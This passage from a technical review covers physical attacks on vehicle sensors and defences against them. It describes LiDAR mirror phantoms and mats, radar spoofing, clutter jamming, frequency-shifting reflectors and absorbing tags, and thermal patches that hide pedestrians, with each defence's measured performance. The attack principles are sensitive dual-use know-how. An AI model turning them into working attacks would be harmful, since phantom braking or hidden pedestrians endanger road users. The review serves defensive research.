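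Waiting for confirmation would normally let the phantom through in the first few scans. MirrorGuard avoids this by holding back the points in the directions of suspected boards, about 5% of a scan on average. In simulation, the driving software received these points 0.73 seconds after the scan and all others after 0.13 seconds. The delay also affects real objects, so if a child stepped out in front of a suspected board, a car at 30 km/h would travel about 6 m before its software received the child's points.

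### Results on recordings and in simulated driving

The nine recordings cover three mirror sizes at three angles. Bouferroum and colleagues labelled the points in 224 scans by hand and found 21,837 that belonged to the phantom car. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of these points overall, and between 93% and 100% in each recording. Its precision was 98.30%. It wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points, or about two per scan, and only one of the 483 was on the car's path.

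Much of the precision comes from the opacity and darkness tests. With the aperture test alone, 58.4% of the points removed were removed correctly. Adding the opacity test raised this to 90.6%, and the complete detector reached 98.3%.

The team also trained five published machine-learning models to find the phantom's points. The table gives each model's recall and precision, in percent, on the real recordings after different kinds of training.

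| Detector | Trained on other real recordings | Trained without the tested mirror angle | Trained only in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 55.8 / 34.8 | 9.3 / 7.6 | 21.7 / 0.9 |
| PointNet | 47.8 / 43.8 | 5.5 / 5.4 | 32.1 / 0.7 |
| WeatherNet | 70.2 / 62.5 | 23.9 / 43.5 | 0.1 / 1.5 |
| SalsaNext | 88.8 / 99.2 | 60.9 / 91.1 | 56.1 / 0.9 |
| LMNet | 98.4 / 97.2 | 50.0 / 97.9 | 3.1 / 2.9 |
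| MirrorGuard (no training) | 96.3 / 98.3 | 96.6 / 99.0 | 96.3 / 98.3, with thresholds set in simulation |

All five models found at least 96.6% of the phantom's points in new simulated drives, but on real data most of the points they removed were real. SalsaNext had a precision of 0.9%, which means it deleted about 110 real points for each phantom point. LMNet matched MirrorGuard when its training included the same site and mirror angle, but its recall fell by half at an angle outside its training range. The models took 196 to 664 ms per scan on an ordinary processor, compared with 59 ms for MirrorGuard.

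MirrorGuard has no trained model, but its designers used knowledge of the attack by Yahia and colleagues. They chose the limits for the small-cluster alarm to match the attack's characteristics, and they took the brightness of the simulated phantoms and mirrors from the real recordings. When they switched off that alarm and a related one for sparse clusters, recall fell to 94.1%, so most of the result doesn't depend on them.

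Deleting the points also mostly kept the driving software from detecting the phantom. In the 85 scored scans with the largest mirror, a false obstacle overlapped the car's path 41 times without MirrorGuard and once with it. The software still detected 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had detected without MirrorGuard. The confidence figures from the original attack need context, because in these recordings CenterPoint, the object detector in the test car, labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of 216 scans. Most of the false obstacles came from a simpler program that groups nearby points without deciding what they are.

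In the closed-loop test, Bouferroum and colleagues used Autoware to drive a simulated car past the mirror at two angles. The car stopped in all 20 attack runs without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 with it. A mirror with its reflection switched off caused no stops, which confirms that the reflection was responsible. The team measured the stops in detail at one angle, where they lasted a median of 0.88 seconds. That was long enough for a following car to hit the stopped car in all five runs, with a simulated driver who took 1.75 seconds to react. There were no collisions with MirrorGuard.

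### Where the results may not hold

All nine recordings come from one site and one type of sensor, and the 224 scored scans cover about 22 seconds of driving. Three of the researchers who developed the attack also worked on MirrorGuard. They don't plan to release the recordings, so other teams would have to make their own to check the figures.

There is even less evidence on false removals in ordinary traffic. MirrorGuard removed nothing in 4,844 simulated scans without an attack. In two public recordings of city driving, which total 459 scans or 46 seconds, it removed no points from the road ahead, but three times it removed points from dark real objects beside the road. By the rule of thumb from the beginning, the true rate of removals from the road ahead could still be as high as 0.65%, or about 235 affected scans an hour.

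Glass-fronted buildings and wet roads could raise that rate because they produce the same kind of reflection without an attacker. The city recordings include a row of shops, but nobody has tested MirrorGuard specifically on glazed facades or wet asphalt. Deleting a harmless reflection would do no damage, but MirrorGuard might also delete a real person behind a shop window. The glass lets some pulses through and reflects others, so the person appears beyond a flat surface, as a reflection does, and only the other tests could keep that person in the scan.

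Bouferroum and colleagues found brighter phantoms harder to remove. Doubling the brightness cut recall to 89.3% on the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation, though the simulated car still didn't stop in any of ten runs. For even brighter phantoms, they recommend switching off the darkness test, which gave 89.2% recall at every brightness they tried. The vehicle's owner would have to choose this setting before knowing which attack to expect.

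The attacker could also make the mirror harder to find. With three quarters of the board's points deleted, recall was 89.0%. A cleaner or better-hidden mirror might return even fewer points, and MirrorGuard has nothing to test if it doesn't find the board.

At higher speeds, MirrorGuard has less time to confirm a phantom. At 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in one of five simulated drives at each of two mirror angles, because the phantom was visible in only three scans. The driving software barely registered the phantom in those drives either. But those drives were on a straight road, where every false object the software's tracker reported was at least 5.9 m to the side of the car's path, so they provide little evidence about braking at that speed.

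Bouferroum and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed, flat mirror that adds an object. MirrorGuard doesn't address hidden objects, such as the traffic cone, or curved mirrors and reflections off two surfaces. It also doesn't cover moving mirrors, which can disturb a machine's estimate of its own position. Nobody has yet tested it on a moving vehicle in real time, and the effects of rain, fog and darkness on the attack and the defence are unknown.

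### Mats that leave a car-shaped gap

A mirror lying flat on the road can cause a false detection without producing any phantom points. It reflects the LiDAR pulses away from the sensor, which leaves an empty patch in the point cloud. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto et al., 2025) found that some object detectors report a car in such a patch because it resembles the shadow a car casts in LiDAR data.

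The training data is part of the cause. The people who labelled the KITTI recordings marked cars even when other objects hid them. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no LiDAR points at all and about 10% contain ten or fewer. A model trained on these examples can learn to detect a car in an empty area of the right shape.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested mirror sheets on five LiDARs and found that they removed 96.5% to 99.8% of the points on average. In simulation, the patch fooled the PointPillars model almost every time from 11 to 21 m away. In physical tests, it succeeded every time at 10 m and 98% of the time at 15 m. SECOND-IoU, another model that divides space into small cells, was similarly vulnerable.

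The attack never fooled PointRCNN, which first decides which individual points belong to objects and then builds boxes from them, so it can't build a box where there are no points. The attack is therefore much narrower than the mirror phantom, which consists of real measurements and reaches every program that uses the point cloud. Kobayashi and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on models trained with KITTI, and they note that other datasets have less strict labelling rules. They also counted every detection with a confidence above 0.1, the default in their software, whereas Bouferroum and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 when they counted mirror phantoms.

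The false car also doesn't last long at higher speeds. In simulation it disappeared once the vehicle was within about 9 m, because the sensor couldn't scan the road that close. A car at 60 km/h goes from 21 m to 11 m away in 0.6 seconds, or six scans. This brief appearance may be enough to start emergency braking, since the researchers give a braking distance of 27 m at this speed.

Kobayashi and colleagues propose a defence called BBValidator and report that it stopped every attack while keeping object detection accurate. Their headline results don't include a false positive rate, which matters because real cars can also return few points when they are partly hidden.

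MirrorGuard would not help against a mat, since it looks for upright boards and there are no phantom points to remove. Shadow-Catcher's idea of checking for the shadow behind an object seems better suited. With a sensor 1.73 m above the road, a car 1.5 m high whose far edge is 15 m away should hide the next 15 × 1.5/0.23 = 98 m of road. The mats were only 5 m long, so the sensor would still record the road just behind them. The claims for Shadow-Catcher are limited to 10 m because an attacker with a laser could remove ground points beyond that distance, but a mat removes them only from the ground it covers.

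## Radar: false distances and speeds

A radar phantom needs a believable speed as well as a believable distance, because radar measures both. An attacker can transmit false echoes, alter the radar's own signal and send it back, or place absorbing and reflecting materials in the scene. Challenge-response can expose some of these attacks, but ordinary radars in other cars, which are growing in number, can cause the same symptoms.

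### How a chirp gives distance and speed

Most car radars are frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radars, a type that Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, also describe as widely used in sensing research. A chirp's frequency rises at a constant rate *S*, the slope, and an echo from distance *R* returns after the time 2*R*/*c*. The difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies, called the beat frequency, is therefore

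f = 2RS/c.

An object 60 m away returns its echo after 0.4 µs, which produces a beat frequency of 8 MHz if the chirp's slope is 20 MHz/µs. The radar calculates the distance as *R* = *cf*/(2*S*). It can separate two objects at the same speed only if their distances differ by at least about *c*/(2*B*), where *B* is the range of frequencies in the chirp. If *B* is 150 MHz, the minimum difference is about 1 m.

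A single chirp is too short to show movement, so the radar sends a series of them, called a frame. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, give 256 chirps as a typical number. If an object moves at speed *v* and the chirps are a time *T* apart, the round trip changes by 2*vT* between chirps. This shifts the phase of the beat signal by

φ = 4πvT/λ,

where λ is the wavelength. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm. An object approaching at 10 m/s moves 0.5 mm in 50 µs, which shortens the round trip by 1 mm and shifts the phase by about a quarter of a cycle.

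Shifts of more than half a cycle are ambiguous. In this example the limit is a speed of λ/(4*T*), or 19.5 m/s, so a car approaching at 30 m/s appears to be moving away at 9 m/s. Real radars need extra measurements to resolve the ambiguity.

The radar then arranges the signal in a grid of distances and speeds, and reports the cells that stand out from their neighbours.

### Transmitting false echoes

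An attacker can create a phantom object by transmitting a copy of the radar's chirp at the right moment. A copy that arrives 0.4 µs after the radar's own chirp began looks like an echo from 60 m. A timing error of 20 ns moves the phantom by 3 m. The attacker can also give the phantom an apparent speed by changing the phase from one chirp to the next.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker already knew the waveform, which made spoofing easier. In *Who is in Control?* (2020), several roadside attackers know the chirps' slope and bandwidth, the number of chirps per frame and the length of the radar's pauses. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021), Komissarov and Wool used a single rogue radar to falsify distance and speed together, so that the phantom moved as a real vehicle could. Their prototype was a software-defined radio, a programmable transmitter and receiver for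 laboratory use.

*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) describes wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars at 76 to 78 GHz, a band that current cars use. The attacks created several moving phantom objects at chosen angles and used noise to hide real ones.

Hunt and colleagues built an attack that works without prior knowledge of the radar's waveform. It uses six received frames to estimate the chirps' slope and spacing and to predict when the next frame will start. In simulation, 90% of the phantom objects appeared within 1.09 m of the intended distance and 0.12 m/s of the intended speed.

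Their physical prototype was much less accurate. It ran at 1.5 GHz, about a fiftieth of a car radar's frequency, and attacked a victim radar that the team had also built from software-defined radio. Over 100 trials, the phantom's distance was off by 7.5 m on average and its speed by 1.4 m/s. The victim radar could only resolve distances to about 6 m, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate a 77 GHz version would be. Hunt and colleagues estimate that the extra radio hardware for such a version would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The attacker must also be in the same direction from the victim radar as the phantom.

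### Hiding a car by raising the threshold

An attacker can hide a real car without weakening its echo. To avoid reporting every patch of clutter, many radars report an object in a cell only if the signal there exceeds a threshold based on the average signal in the surrounding cells. Suppose the threshold is ten times that average. If the surrounding cells average 1 unit, the car's echo of 50 units exceeds the threshold of 10. If an attacker raises the average to 6 units, the threshold becomes 60 and the radar no longer reports the car.

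Hunt and colleagues produced this clutter by transmitting chirps with a slope slightly different from the radar's. In simulation, detection fell steeply for objects beyond about 25 m, the distance at which the attacker's signal was roughly as strong as the object's echo.

In an outdoor test with the 1.5 GHz prototype, the attacker and the victim radar stood 15 m apart while a car drove away at 9 m/s. The radar lost the car as soon as the attack began, when the car was 50 m away. In another test, the attacker's equipment was in the boot of a car that pulled away from the victim. The radar stopped detecting this car and reported one approaching at 12 m/s. A vehicle that acted on this reading might brake for a car that wasn't there and fail to track the real one.

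### Reflectors that shift the frequency

Predicting the radar's chirps is the hard part of these attacks. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues) avoids this need by sending the radar's own signal back. Its device receives the chirp, shifts its frequency slightly, amplifies it and returns it. Unlike a passive reflector, the device needs power and emits a signal, but the false echo still stops when the radar pauses, which is an advantage for the attacker.

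Lowering an echo's frequency increases the beat frequency, so the object seems farther away. Raising the echo's frequency makes the object seem closer. A device that only delayed the signal could not make the object seem closer, because it would have to transmit before the chirp arrived. It could only add distance.

The same frequency shift also changes the phase between chirps and therefore the measured speed. Vennam and colleagues could set distance and speed separately because phase repeats after a full cycle. With chirps 50 µs apart, shifts that differ by 20 kHz give the same speed. At a slope of 20 MHz/µs, a 20 kHz difference changes the distance by only 15 cm. The attacker can therefore choose the distance in 15 cm steps and then set the speed with a smaller adjustment to the frequency shift. The device also varies its amplification so that a nearer phantom returns a stronger signal,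 as a real object would.

Vennam and colleagues tested the device outdoors on a commercial 24 GHz radar mounted on a vehicle and falsified its readings at up to 100 m, including while moving. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, although the latest car radars use 76 to 81 GHz, so attacking them would require different hardware.

### Tags that absorb or reflect

In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) made passive tags, which need no electronics, from absorbing foam, tin foil and grids of fine copper wire. The foam weakens an object's echo, the foil creates a strong echo that can drown out others, and the grid blocks waves that vibrate parallel to its wires. They used a simulator to choose each tag's material, pattern, size and position for the intended false reading. Across 20 real environments, they report success rates of 97% for distance, 96% for direction and 91% for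 speed.

In one feasibility test, placing the foam in front of a metal reflector 4 m from a radar made the reflector's peak disappear from the data. The foam is rated to reduce the signal by 20 dB, to a hundredth of its strength, but only from 18 to 40 GHz, so the following estimate doesn't carry over to a 77 GHz radar. The echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an echo 100 times weaker shortens the detection range by a factor of 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. A radar that normally detects an object at 150 m would not detect it until about 47 m if the foam fully covered the object.

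Hunt and colleagues point out that a tag's effect is fixed once it is in place, and that its designer must know the radar's settings and the surroundings. *mmVanish* extends the hiding attack to several radars. TileMask, another passive attack, uses reflections to mislead the model that detects objects in the radar data.

The table shows how close each test came to a radar in a production car.

| Study | Attack | Radar or test | Result |
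|---|---|---|---|
| Komissarov and Wool | Transmitted echoes | Prototype with software-defined radio | Distance and speed falsified together |
| *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* | Transmitted echoes and noise | Automotive-grade radars, 76–78 GHz | Several moving phantoms at chosen angles |
| Hunt and colleagues | Transmitted echoes and clutter | Simulation; software-defined radios at 1.5 GHz | Cars added, hidden or moved; successful over 95% of the time |
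| Vennam and colleagues | Frequency-shifting reflector | Commercial 24 GHz radar on a vehicle | Distance and speed falsified at up to 100 m |
| Chen and colleagues | Passive tags | Simulation; physical tests in 20 environments | 91–97% success, depending on the quantity falsified |

### Stopping the transmitter to find the attacker

The simplest challenge-response test is to stop transmitting. A real object only reflects the radar's signal, so its echo should disappear, and any signal that remains must come from another transmitter. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) presents PyCRA, a detector based on this test that switches the sensor's transmitter off at random moments an attacker can't predict.

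An attacker may notice the silence and stop too, but electronics can't respond instantly. In one example, the attacker's signal took 2 ms to fade. The sensor's own signal also took time to fade, in fact much longer, so PyCRA uses a model of the sensor to predict the normal decay. It then averages the squared residual *z* over a window of *N* samples,

g = (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_N²)/N,

and raises an alarm if *g* exceeds a threshold set from the sensor's normal noise. To give the attacker even less time, the sensor can first weaken its signal so that the start of the silence is harder to notice.

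This test should suit radar well, because echoes from within 150 m stop arriving 1 µs after the radar stops transmitting. An attacker who transmits on a predicted schedule, as Hunt and colleagues did, would keep sending chirps while the radar was silent. But Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on the kind of magnetic sensor that measures wheel speed and on radio-tag readers, so their tests give no recall or false positive rate for radar.

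PyCRA also assumes that the measured object is trustworthy. Shoukry and colleagues considered this reasonable for radar because altering the surroundings seemed impractical. The later reflectors and tags undermine that assumption. The device by Vennam and colleagues stops when the radar stops, and a piece of foam or foil never transmits, so both pass PyCRA's test.

### Changing the slope

Changing the chirp's slope can expose a frequency-shifting reflector. If the reflector changes the beat frequency by Δ*f*, it changes the measured distance by

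ΔR = c·Δf/(2S).

A device that shifts the signal's frequency by 2 MHz adds 15 m to the measured distance at a slope of 20 MHz/µs, but 12 m at 25 MHz/µs. A device that delays the signal by 100 ns adds 15 m at both slopes, because the beat frequency grows with the slope as it does for a real object. The table compares the two devices, each 40 m from the radar, with a real car at 55 m.

| Source of the echo | Distance measured at 20 MHz/µs | Distance measured at 25 MHz/µs |
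|---|---|---|
| Real car at 55 m | 55 m | 55 m |
| Reflector at 40 m that lowers the frequency by 2 MHz | 55 m | 52 m |
| Repeater at 40 m that delays the signal by 100 ns | 55 m | 55 m |

The radar can detect the 3 m difference if its distance resolution is about 1 m. It also has to allow for movement between the two measurements. If they are 50 ms apart, a car closing at 30 m/s comes 1.5 m nearer in that time.

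The repeater passes this test, but it can only add distance. If a radar changed its slope unpredictably, this attacker could therefore place phantoms only behind the repeater. Causing sudden braking would be harder, because the repeater would have to be closer to the victim than the phantom is.

Vennam and colleagues' device estimates the radar's settings periodically, so it could follow occasional changes. To follow a slope that changed with every chirp, it would have to identify each new slope while the chirp was still arriving. A faster reflector might manage this, because the two chirps in the example already differ by 5 MHz after 1 µs. The first part of its echo would still have the wrong shift, much like the signal that remains when an attacker reacts late to PyCRA's silence.

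One drawback of varying the slope is that steeper slopes reduce the radar's maximum range. If the receiver accepts beat frequencies up to 15 MHz, the limit Hunt and colleagues give for one common radar chip, the radar can measure up to 112 m at 20 MHz/µs but only up to 90 m at 25 MHz/µs. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues, 2026) left sequences of different slopes out of its comparison partly because the radar's performance would vary.

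### Random timing and frequency hopping

Radars can also vary when a frame starts or which frequencies it uses. Either change keeps a prepared false echo from appearing where the attacker intended, just as random pulse timing does for a LiDAR. A timing error of 1 µs shifts the false echo by 150 m.

Hunt and colleagues tested their own attack against a radar that shifted the timing of its frames by random offsets, nearly always below 3 µs. The phantoms no longer appeared where the attacker wanted them. But the attacker then detected the randomisation and instead spread clutter over about 1,000 m of distance and 200 m/s of speed, which still hid the real car.

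Frequency hopping moves the whole chirp to a different part of the band. The BlueFMCW radar design hops at random to reduce interference and spoofing. If an attacker transmits at the old frequency, most of the signal falls outside the receiver's band. A frequency-shifting reflector still works after a hop, as long as its antennas and electronics cover the new frequency. Hopping doesn't reveal the reflector either, because the distance the reflector adds depends on the chirp's slope, not its starting frequency.

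Not every car could add these measures through a software update. In 2023, Hunt and colleagues wrote that no commercially available millimetre-wave radar randomised its chirp spacing, slope and frame duration from frame to frame. Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues (2026) write in *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* that radars now on the market probably use a fixed starting frequency, and that arbitrary changes from chirp to chirp are still difficult to build.

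### Does the distance change at the measured speed?

A cheaper check uses only the radar's normal output. If the phase shift gives an approach speed of 10 m/s, an object 60 m away should be 50 m away one second later. If it is still at 60 m, one of the measurements is wrong. The detector can use the residual

e = (R₂ − R₁) + v·t,

where *v* is the average approach speed over the time *t*, and raise an alarm when *e* is large. In this example *e* is 10 m.

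The detector needs more than two neighbouring frames, because when frames are 50 ms apart, a 1 m error in distance causes a 20 m/s error in the speed calculated from them. Averaging over a second makes the check far more precise but delays the alarm.

Some real objects also fail the check. The strongest reflection from a lorry may jump from its rear to its cab, which changes the measured distance by several metres when the measured speed doesn't account for the change. A radar that hasn't resolved the speed ambiguity would report the wrong speed for a fast oncoming car. A developer would have to measure how often real objects fail the check in traffic before choosing a threshold.

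The check works against an attacker who falsifies only the distance or sets the speed carelessly. It gives little protection against more capable attacks, which researchers designed with the consistency of distance and speed in mind. Komissarov and Wool matched the two in 2021, Hunt and colleagues move their phantom in each frame according to its false speed, and Vennam and colleagues can set distance and speed separately. Timing errors might still reveal the phantom, but only if they vary from frame to frame, because with a constant distance error of 7 m, for example, the distance would still change at the right speed.

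Comparison with a camera or LiDAR may catch a phantom that is consistent within the radar data, unless the attacker falsifies those sensors too.

### Phantoms from other cars' radars

A radar can also receive chirps from other cars. If another radar uses a very different slope, the beat frequency sweeps quickly through the receiver's band and mostly adds noise. With a slope difference of 5 MHz/µs, the beat frequency crosses a 15 MHz band in 3 µs. If both radars use the same slope, the beat frequency stays constant, as it does for a real echo, and the receiving radar may report a phantom object.

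Bazzi and colleagues argue that such matches are likely because manufacturers use a limited number of settings. Car radars share a band, mostly between 77 and 81 GHz, without coordination. The researchers don't consider interference critical today, but their simulations of highways where every vehicle has radar found a high risk of malfunction in dense traffic. Switching to a random frequency with every chirp worked best, provided the available band was wide enough. Choosing the frequency by the compass direction the radar faces helped little.

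Miccoli and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, simulated a six-lane highway with 150 vehicles per kilometre and five radars on each vehicle. They counted a frame as lost if other radars corrupted at least 20% of its chirps, and three lost frames in a row as a failure. Hopping on every chirp was the worst method for the forward-facing radars when there was little bandwidth, but the best when there was a lot.

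The 20% limit helps explain this reversal. A frame in the simulation has 2,000 chirps. If each hopping chirp has a 10% chance of a collision, about 200 are corrupted and nearly every frame is usable. At 30%, about 600 are corrupted and nearly every frame is lost. With a fixed frequency, some radars have constant interference while others have none.

Miccoli and colleagues also tested two methods that change a radar's frequency only when it measures interference. One listens between frames, and the other counts corrupted chirps during a frame. For the forward-facing radars, counting worked better than listening when bandwidth was scarce, but worse when there was more. The radars were simulated at 140 GHz, a band under consideration for future cars, but the researchers expect the trends to hold at other frequencies. Neither study measured how often an attack detector would raise a false alarm.

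Listening between frames is nearly the same measurement as PyCRA's silence test, and a neighbouring car's radar triggers that test just as an attacker does. When Miccoli and colleagues set a low power threshold, the simulated radar often exceeded it. A higher threshold would ignore most traffic but also miss a weak attacker. If a silent interval picked up another car's radar in only 1% of frames, a radar with 20 frames a second would raise 12 false alarms a minute.

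Tracking the phantom could rule out some of these cases. Suppose another car's radar sends identical chirps but its clock runs 10 parts per million faster. The time between the two radars' chirps then changes by 10 µs every second, which the victim radar measures as a distance changing at 1,500 m/s. A tracker can reject that speed as impossible. If the clocks differed by 0.1 parts per million, the phantom would appear to move at 15 m/s, a normal speed for a car.

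The vehicle may not need to know whether a phantom object comes from interference or an attack to make its next driving decision. It could change its radar's frequency and chirp slope and keep only the objects that stay at the same distance. This would remove many phantoms of both kinds, but not those from a repeater that sends the radar's own signal back after a delay. The cause matters more to the manufacturer, which has to report attacks under UN Regulation No. 155 and would have to find them among many more cases of harmless interference from other cars.

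## Thermal cameras: people hidden by altered heat patterns

A thermal camera emits no signal, so an attacker can't send it a false echo. Most published attacks change how warm a person looks so that the detection model misses that person. The thermal check that Yahia and colleagues proposed for mirror phantoms has the same weakness, because it could classify a person who looks cold as a reflection.

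### Emitted and reflected heat

The mix of emitted and reflected heat that a thermal camera records depends on the surface's emissivity ε, a number between 0 and 1. Emission is proportional to ε and to the fourth power of the surface's absolute temperature. An opaque surface reflects the share 1 − ε of the radiation that arrives from its surroundings. The total corresponds to an apparent temperature:

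T_apparent⁴ = ε·T⁴ + (1 − ε)·T_surroundings⁴.

This is a simplification, because it ignores the air in between and the limited range of wavelengths that a real camera records.

Suppose a surface is at 33 °C, about skin temperature, and its surroundings are at −10 °C. With an emissivity of 0.95, close to that of skin, it appears to be at about 31 °C. With an emissivity of 0.3, it appears to be at about 5 °C, although it is still at 33 °C.

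The difference in apparent temperature shrinks in warm surroundings. At 303 K (30 °C), the same two surfaces appear to be at about 33 °C and 31 °C. The success of an attack that changes only the emissivity therefore depends on the weather. If the attacker heats or cools the surface instead, success depends on how warm the rest of the body looks.

### From light bulbs to cold patches

The earliest attacks changed the temperatures that a thermal camera records. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues fooled a thermal person detector with a board of small light bulbs (described in Strack, Waseda and colleagues, *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, 2023). In 2022, Zhu's team made clothing with a pattern like a QR code. *HOTCOLD Block* (2022) reports that this clothing used aerogel, an insulating material, and presents another attack that uses wearable warming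 and cooling pastes. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) also used insulating material, with an optimisation program to choose the shape and position of each piece.

In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that these attacks need a new design for each person, pose or scene. Their universal physical patch attack (UPPA) uses one pattern of cold patches for everyone. They call it the first universal physical attack on thermal pedestrian detection, although Strack and colleagues had already described the HOTCOLD patch as universal.

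A search program tries many patch patterns on recorded images and keeps the one that most reduces the detection model's confidence that a pedestrian is present. The program needs the model's scores but no access to the model's internals. The patches have smooth, curved edges because heat spreading and the low resolution of thermal cameras would blur fine detail. They stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours without power and look dark against a warmer body.

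Hu and colleagues tested UPPA in software on nine models and five collections of thermal images, with a separate pattern for each combination. They counted a success when the model's confidence in a pedestrian it had previously detected fell below 0.5. The average success rate over the nine models ranged from 53% to 78%, depending on the collection. On the collection used for most of the tests, UPPA hid 89.9% of pedestrians from Faster R-CNN but only 20.2% from DETR, a model that relates distant parts of an image to each other. The same pattern can be used for different wearers, but it may not work on a different model. One designed for YOLOv3 worked on DETR only 14.3% of the time.

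The physical test used only YOLOv3 and 232 images of a pedestrian wearing the patches. Every attack succeeded at 4.8 to 6.0 m, but the success rate fell to 87.1% at 7.8 m and 85.3% at 8.4 m. The reported overall rate is 92.59%, slightly below the average of the rates at each distance, which is about 95%.

These distances are too short to show whether a car would hit someone. At 50 km/h a car covers 8.4 m in 0.6 seconds, so it would have to detect the pedestrian from much farther away to stop. The patches' details blur at longer range, which weakens the attack, but a distant pedestrian is also harder to detect even without a patch.

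The attack's effectiveness may also depend on the season, because a 24 °C patch is colder than skin or thin summer clothing but could be warmer than the outside of a winter coat. In the photographed demonstration, the patches were inside a transparent raincoat. Hu and colleagues say opaque clothing could conceal them, but another layer of cloth might also blur the heat pattern.

### A patch that changes with the background

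*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) changes emissivity instead of temperature. It uses an array of 24 elements, and a small voltage changes the emissivity of each by 0.32, so the wearer can switch between a pattern designed for open country and one designed for a city. The device is intended for military camouflage. Pedestrians who hide from cars mainly endanger themselves, so these attacks are more likely to be useful against security robots and surveillance drones.

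The researchers measured an apparent temperature difference of 2 to 3 °C between the array's light and dark elements. The formula gives that difference for an array near skin temperature when the surroundings are roughly 6 to 9 °C cooler, so the pattern would fade on a hot day.

In software tests, the attack hid 81.2% of people from YOLOv5 and 85.8% from RetinaNet, but only 49.5% from DETR and 24.0% from YOLOv8. Chen and colleagues then made fixed patches from aluminium foil and insulating tape. The patches had an average success rate of 94.5% indoors, at distances of 2 to 8 m and from three angles. The table shows the outdoor results.

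| Patch | Success in open country | Success in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general pattern | 82.4% | 52.8% |
| Fixed, pattern for open country | 91.2% | 31.0% |
| Fixed, pattern for the city | 68.6% | 80.4% |
| Switchable array, pattern for open country | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| Switchable array, pattern for the city | 68.6% | 56.3% |

Choosing the right pattern improved the array's success rate by about 14 percentage points in each setting. Even then, the array did hardly any better than the fixed patch with a general pattern. One likely reason is that its grid is coarser than the 48-cell pattern of the fixed patches. The abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.55% for the dynamic patch, but this figure isn't in any of the paper's tables.

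The physical tests counted a person as detected at a confidence of 0.3, whereas UPPA's used 0.5. A lower threshold makes hiding harder, so the two papers' success rates aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues report consistent behaviour beyond 15 m, but the main text gives no success rate for those distances.

### Why defences for colour images work poorly

A printed patch for an ordinary camera often contains fine, high-contrast texture, which many defences try to detect or smooth away. Thermal images have little texture. A cold patch appears in them as a smooth dark area, much like a rucksack or cool clothing, and smoothing barely changes it.

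*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) tested five clean-up methods, including smoothing and JPEG compression, on thermal images of pedestrians. Without a defence, patches with optimised shapes and positions hid 84.4% of the pedestrians from YOLOv3. With the five methods, the figure was still between 73.4% and 83.6%. These methods were not designed specifically against patches, so their failure is only weak evidence that defences designed for that purpose would fail too.

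The paper's own defence, DIFFender, uses an image-generating model to find areas that look out of place and repaint them. It worked well on colour images, but on thermal images the unmodified version made YOLOv3 miss 42.2% of the pedestrians even when there was no attack. This was partly because the image-generating model was trained mainly on colour images and could paint details from them into a thermal scene.

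The researchers then adapted DIFFender with ten thermal images and eight attacked examples. They also trained it to preserve edges and reduce sudden local changes in temperature. The attack's success rate fell to 14.8%, and the share of unattacked pedestrians missed fell to 7.0%. In a physical test with a different patch, DIFFender reduced the success rate from 76.6% to 19.5% when the wearer faced the camera, and from 53.9% to 28.9% at an angle of 30°. Missing 7% of unattacked pedestrians is still a serious drawback for a vehicle, especially as the model had originally recognised the people in the test images with high confidence.

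Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of defence against UPPA, using YOLOv3 and one collection of images.

| Defence | UPPA's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 86.2% |
| Locating the patch and filling it in from the surrounding image | 66.1% |
| Training the model on attacked images | 28.2% |
| The same training, with the patch redesigned against the retrained model | 36.9% |

The last row shows that an adaptive attacker regained only part of the lost success rate. Retraining the model was therefore the much better defence, although the results don't include the retrained model's accuracy on unattacked pedestrians. Retraining also gives no warning when an attack succeeds. The main text of *AdvDyn* reports no tests against defences, but its attack's low success rate against YOLOv8 suggests that the choice of model matters.

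### An alarm for patches

Strack and colleagues proposed POD (patch-based occlusion-aware detection), which does report the patch. It is an ordinary object detector with an extra class called "patch". During training, a program adds randomly placed squares to thermal images. Some squares are black, some contain noise and others invert the brightness of the image underneath. The model learns to draw boxes around the people and the squares.

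Compared with ordinary training, POD raised the average precision of person detection, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more people with fewer false detections. The score rose from 0.36 to 0.76 against simulated HOTCOLD patches, from 0.50 to 0.91 against patches with optimised shapes and positions, and from 0.92 to 0.94 on unattacked images.

Part of the attacks' effect comes from covering the body. Even a patch of random noise reduced the ordinary model's score from 0.92 to 0.64. This helps explain why training with random squares works against patches the model has never seen.

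The paper gives no recall or false positive rate for the patch alarm. The main test set contained only 84 images with 154 people, and all the attacks were simulated. Rucksacks and wet clothing could look like patches, so a developer would have to measure how often the alarm goes off for ordinary pedestrians. The paper also doesn't report a test with an attacker who shapes the patch to avoid being detected as the new class.

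### Comparing visible and thermal images

In daylight, a vehicle could catch both UPPA and AdvDyn with a simple check that raises an alarm when its ordinary camera detects a pedestrian and its thermal camera doesn't. A person wearing cold patches or foil is still recognizable as a person in an ordinary camera's image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their patch works only in the thermal band.

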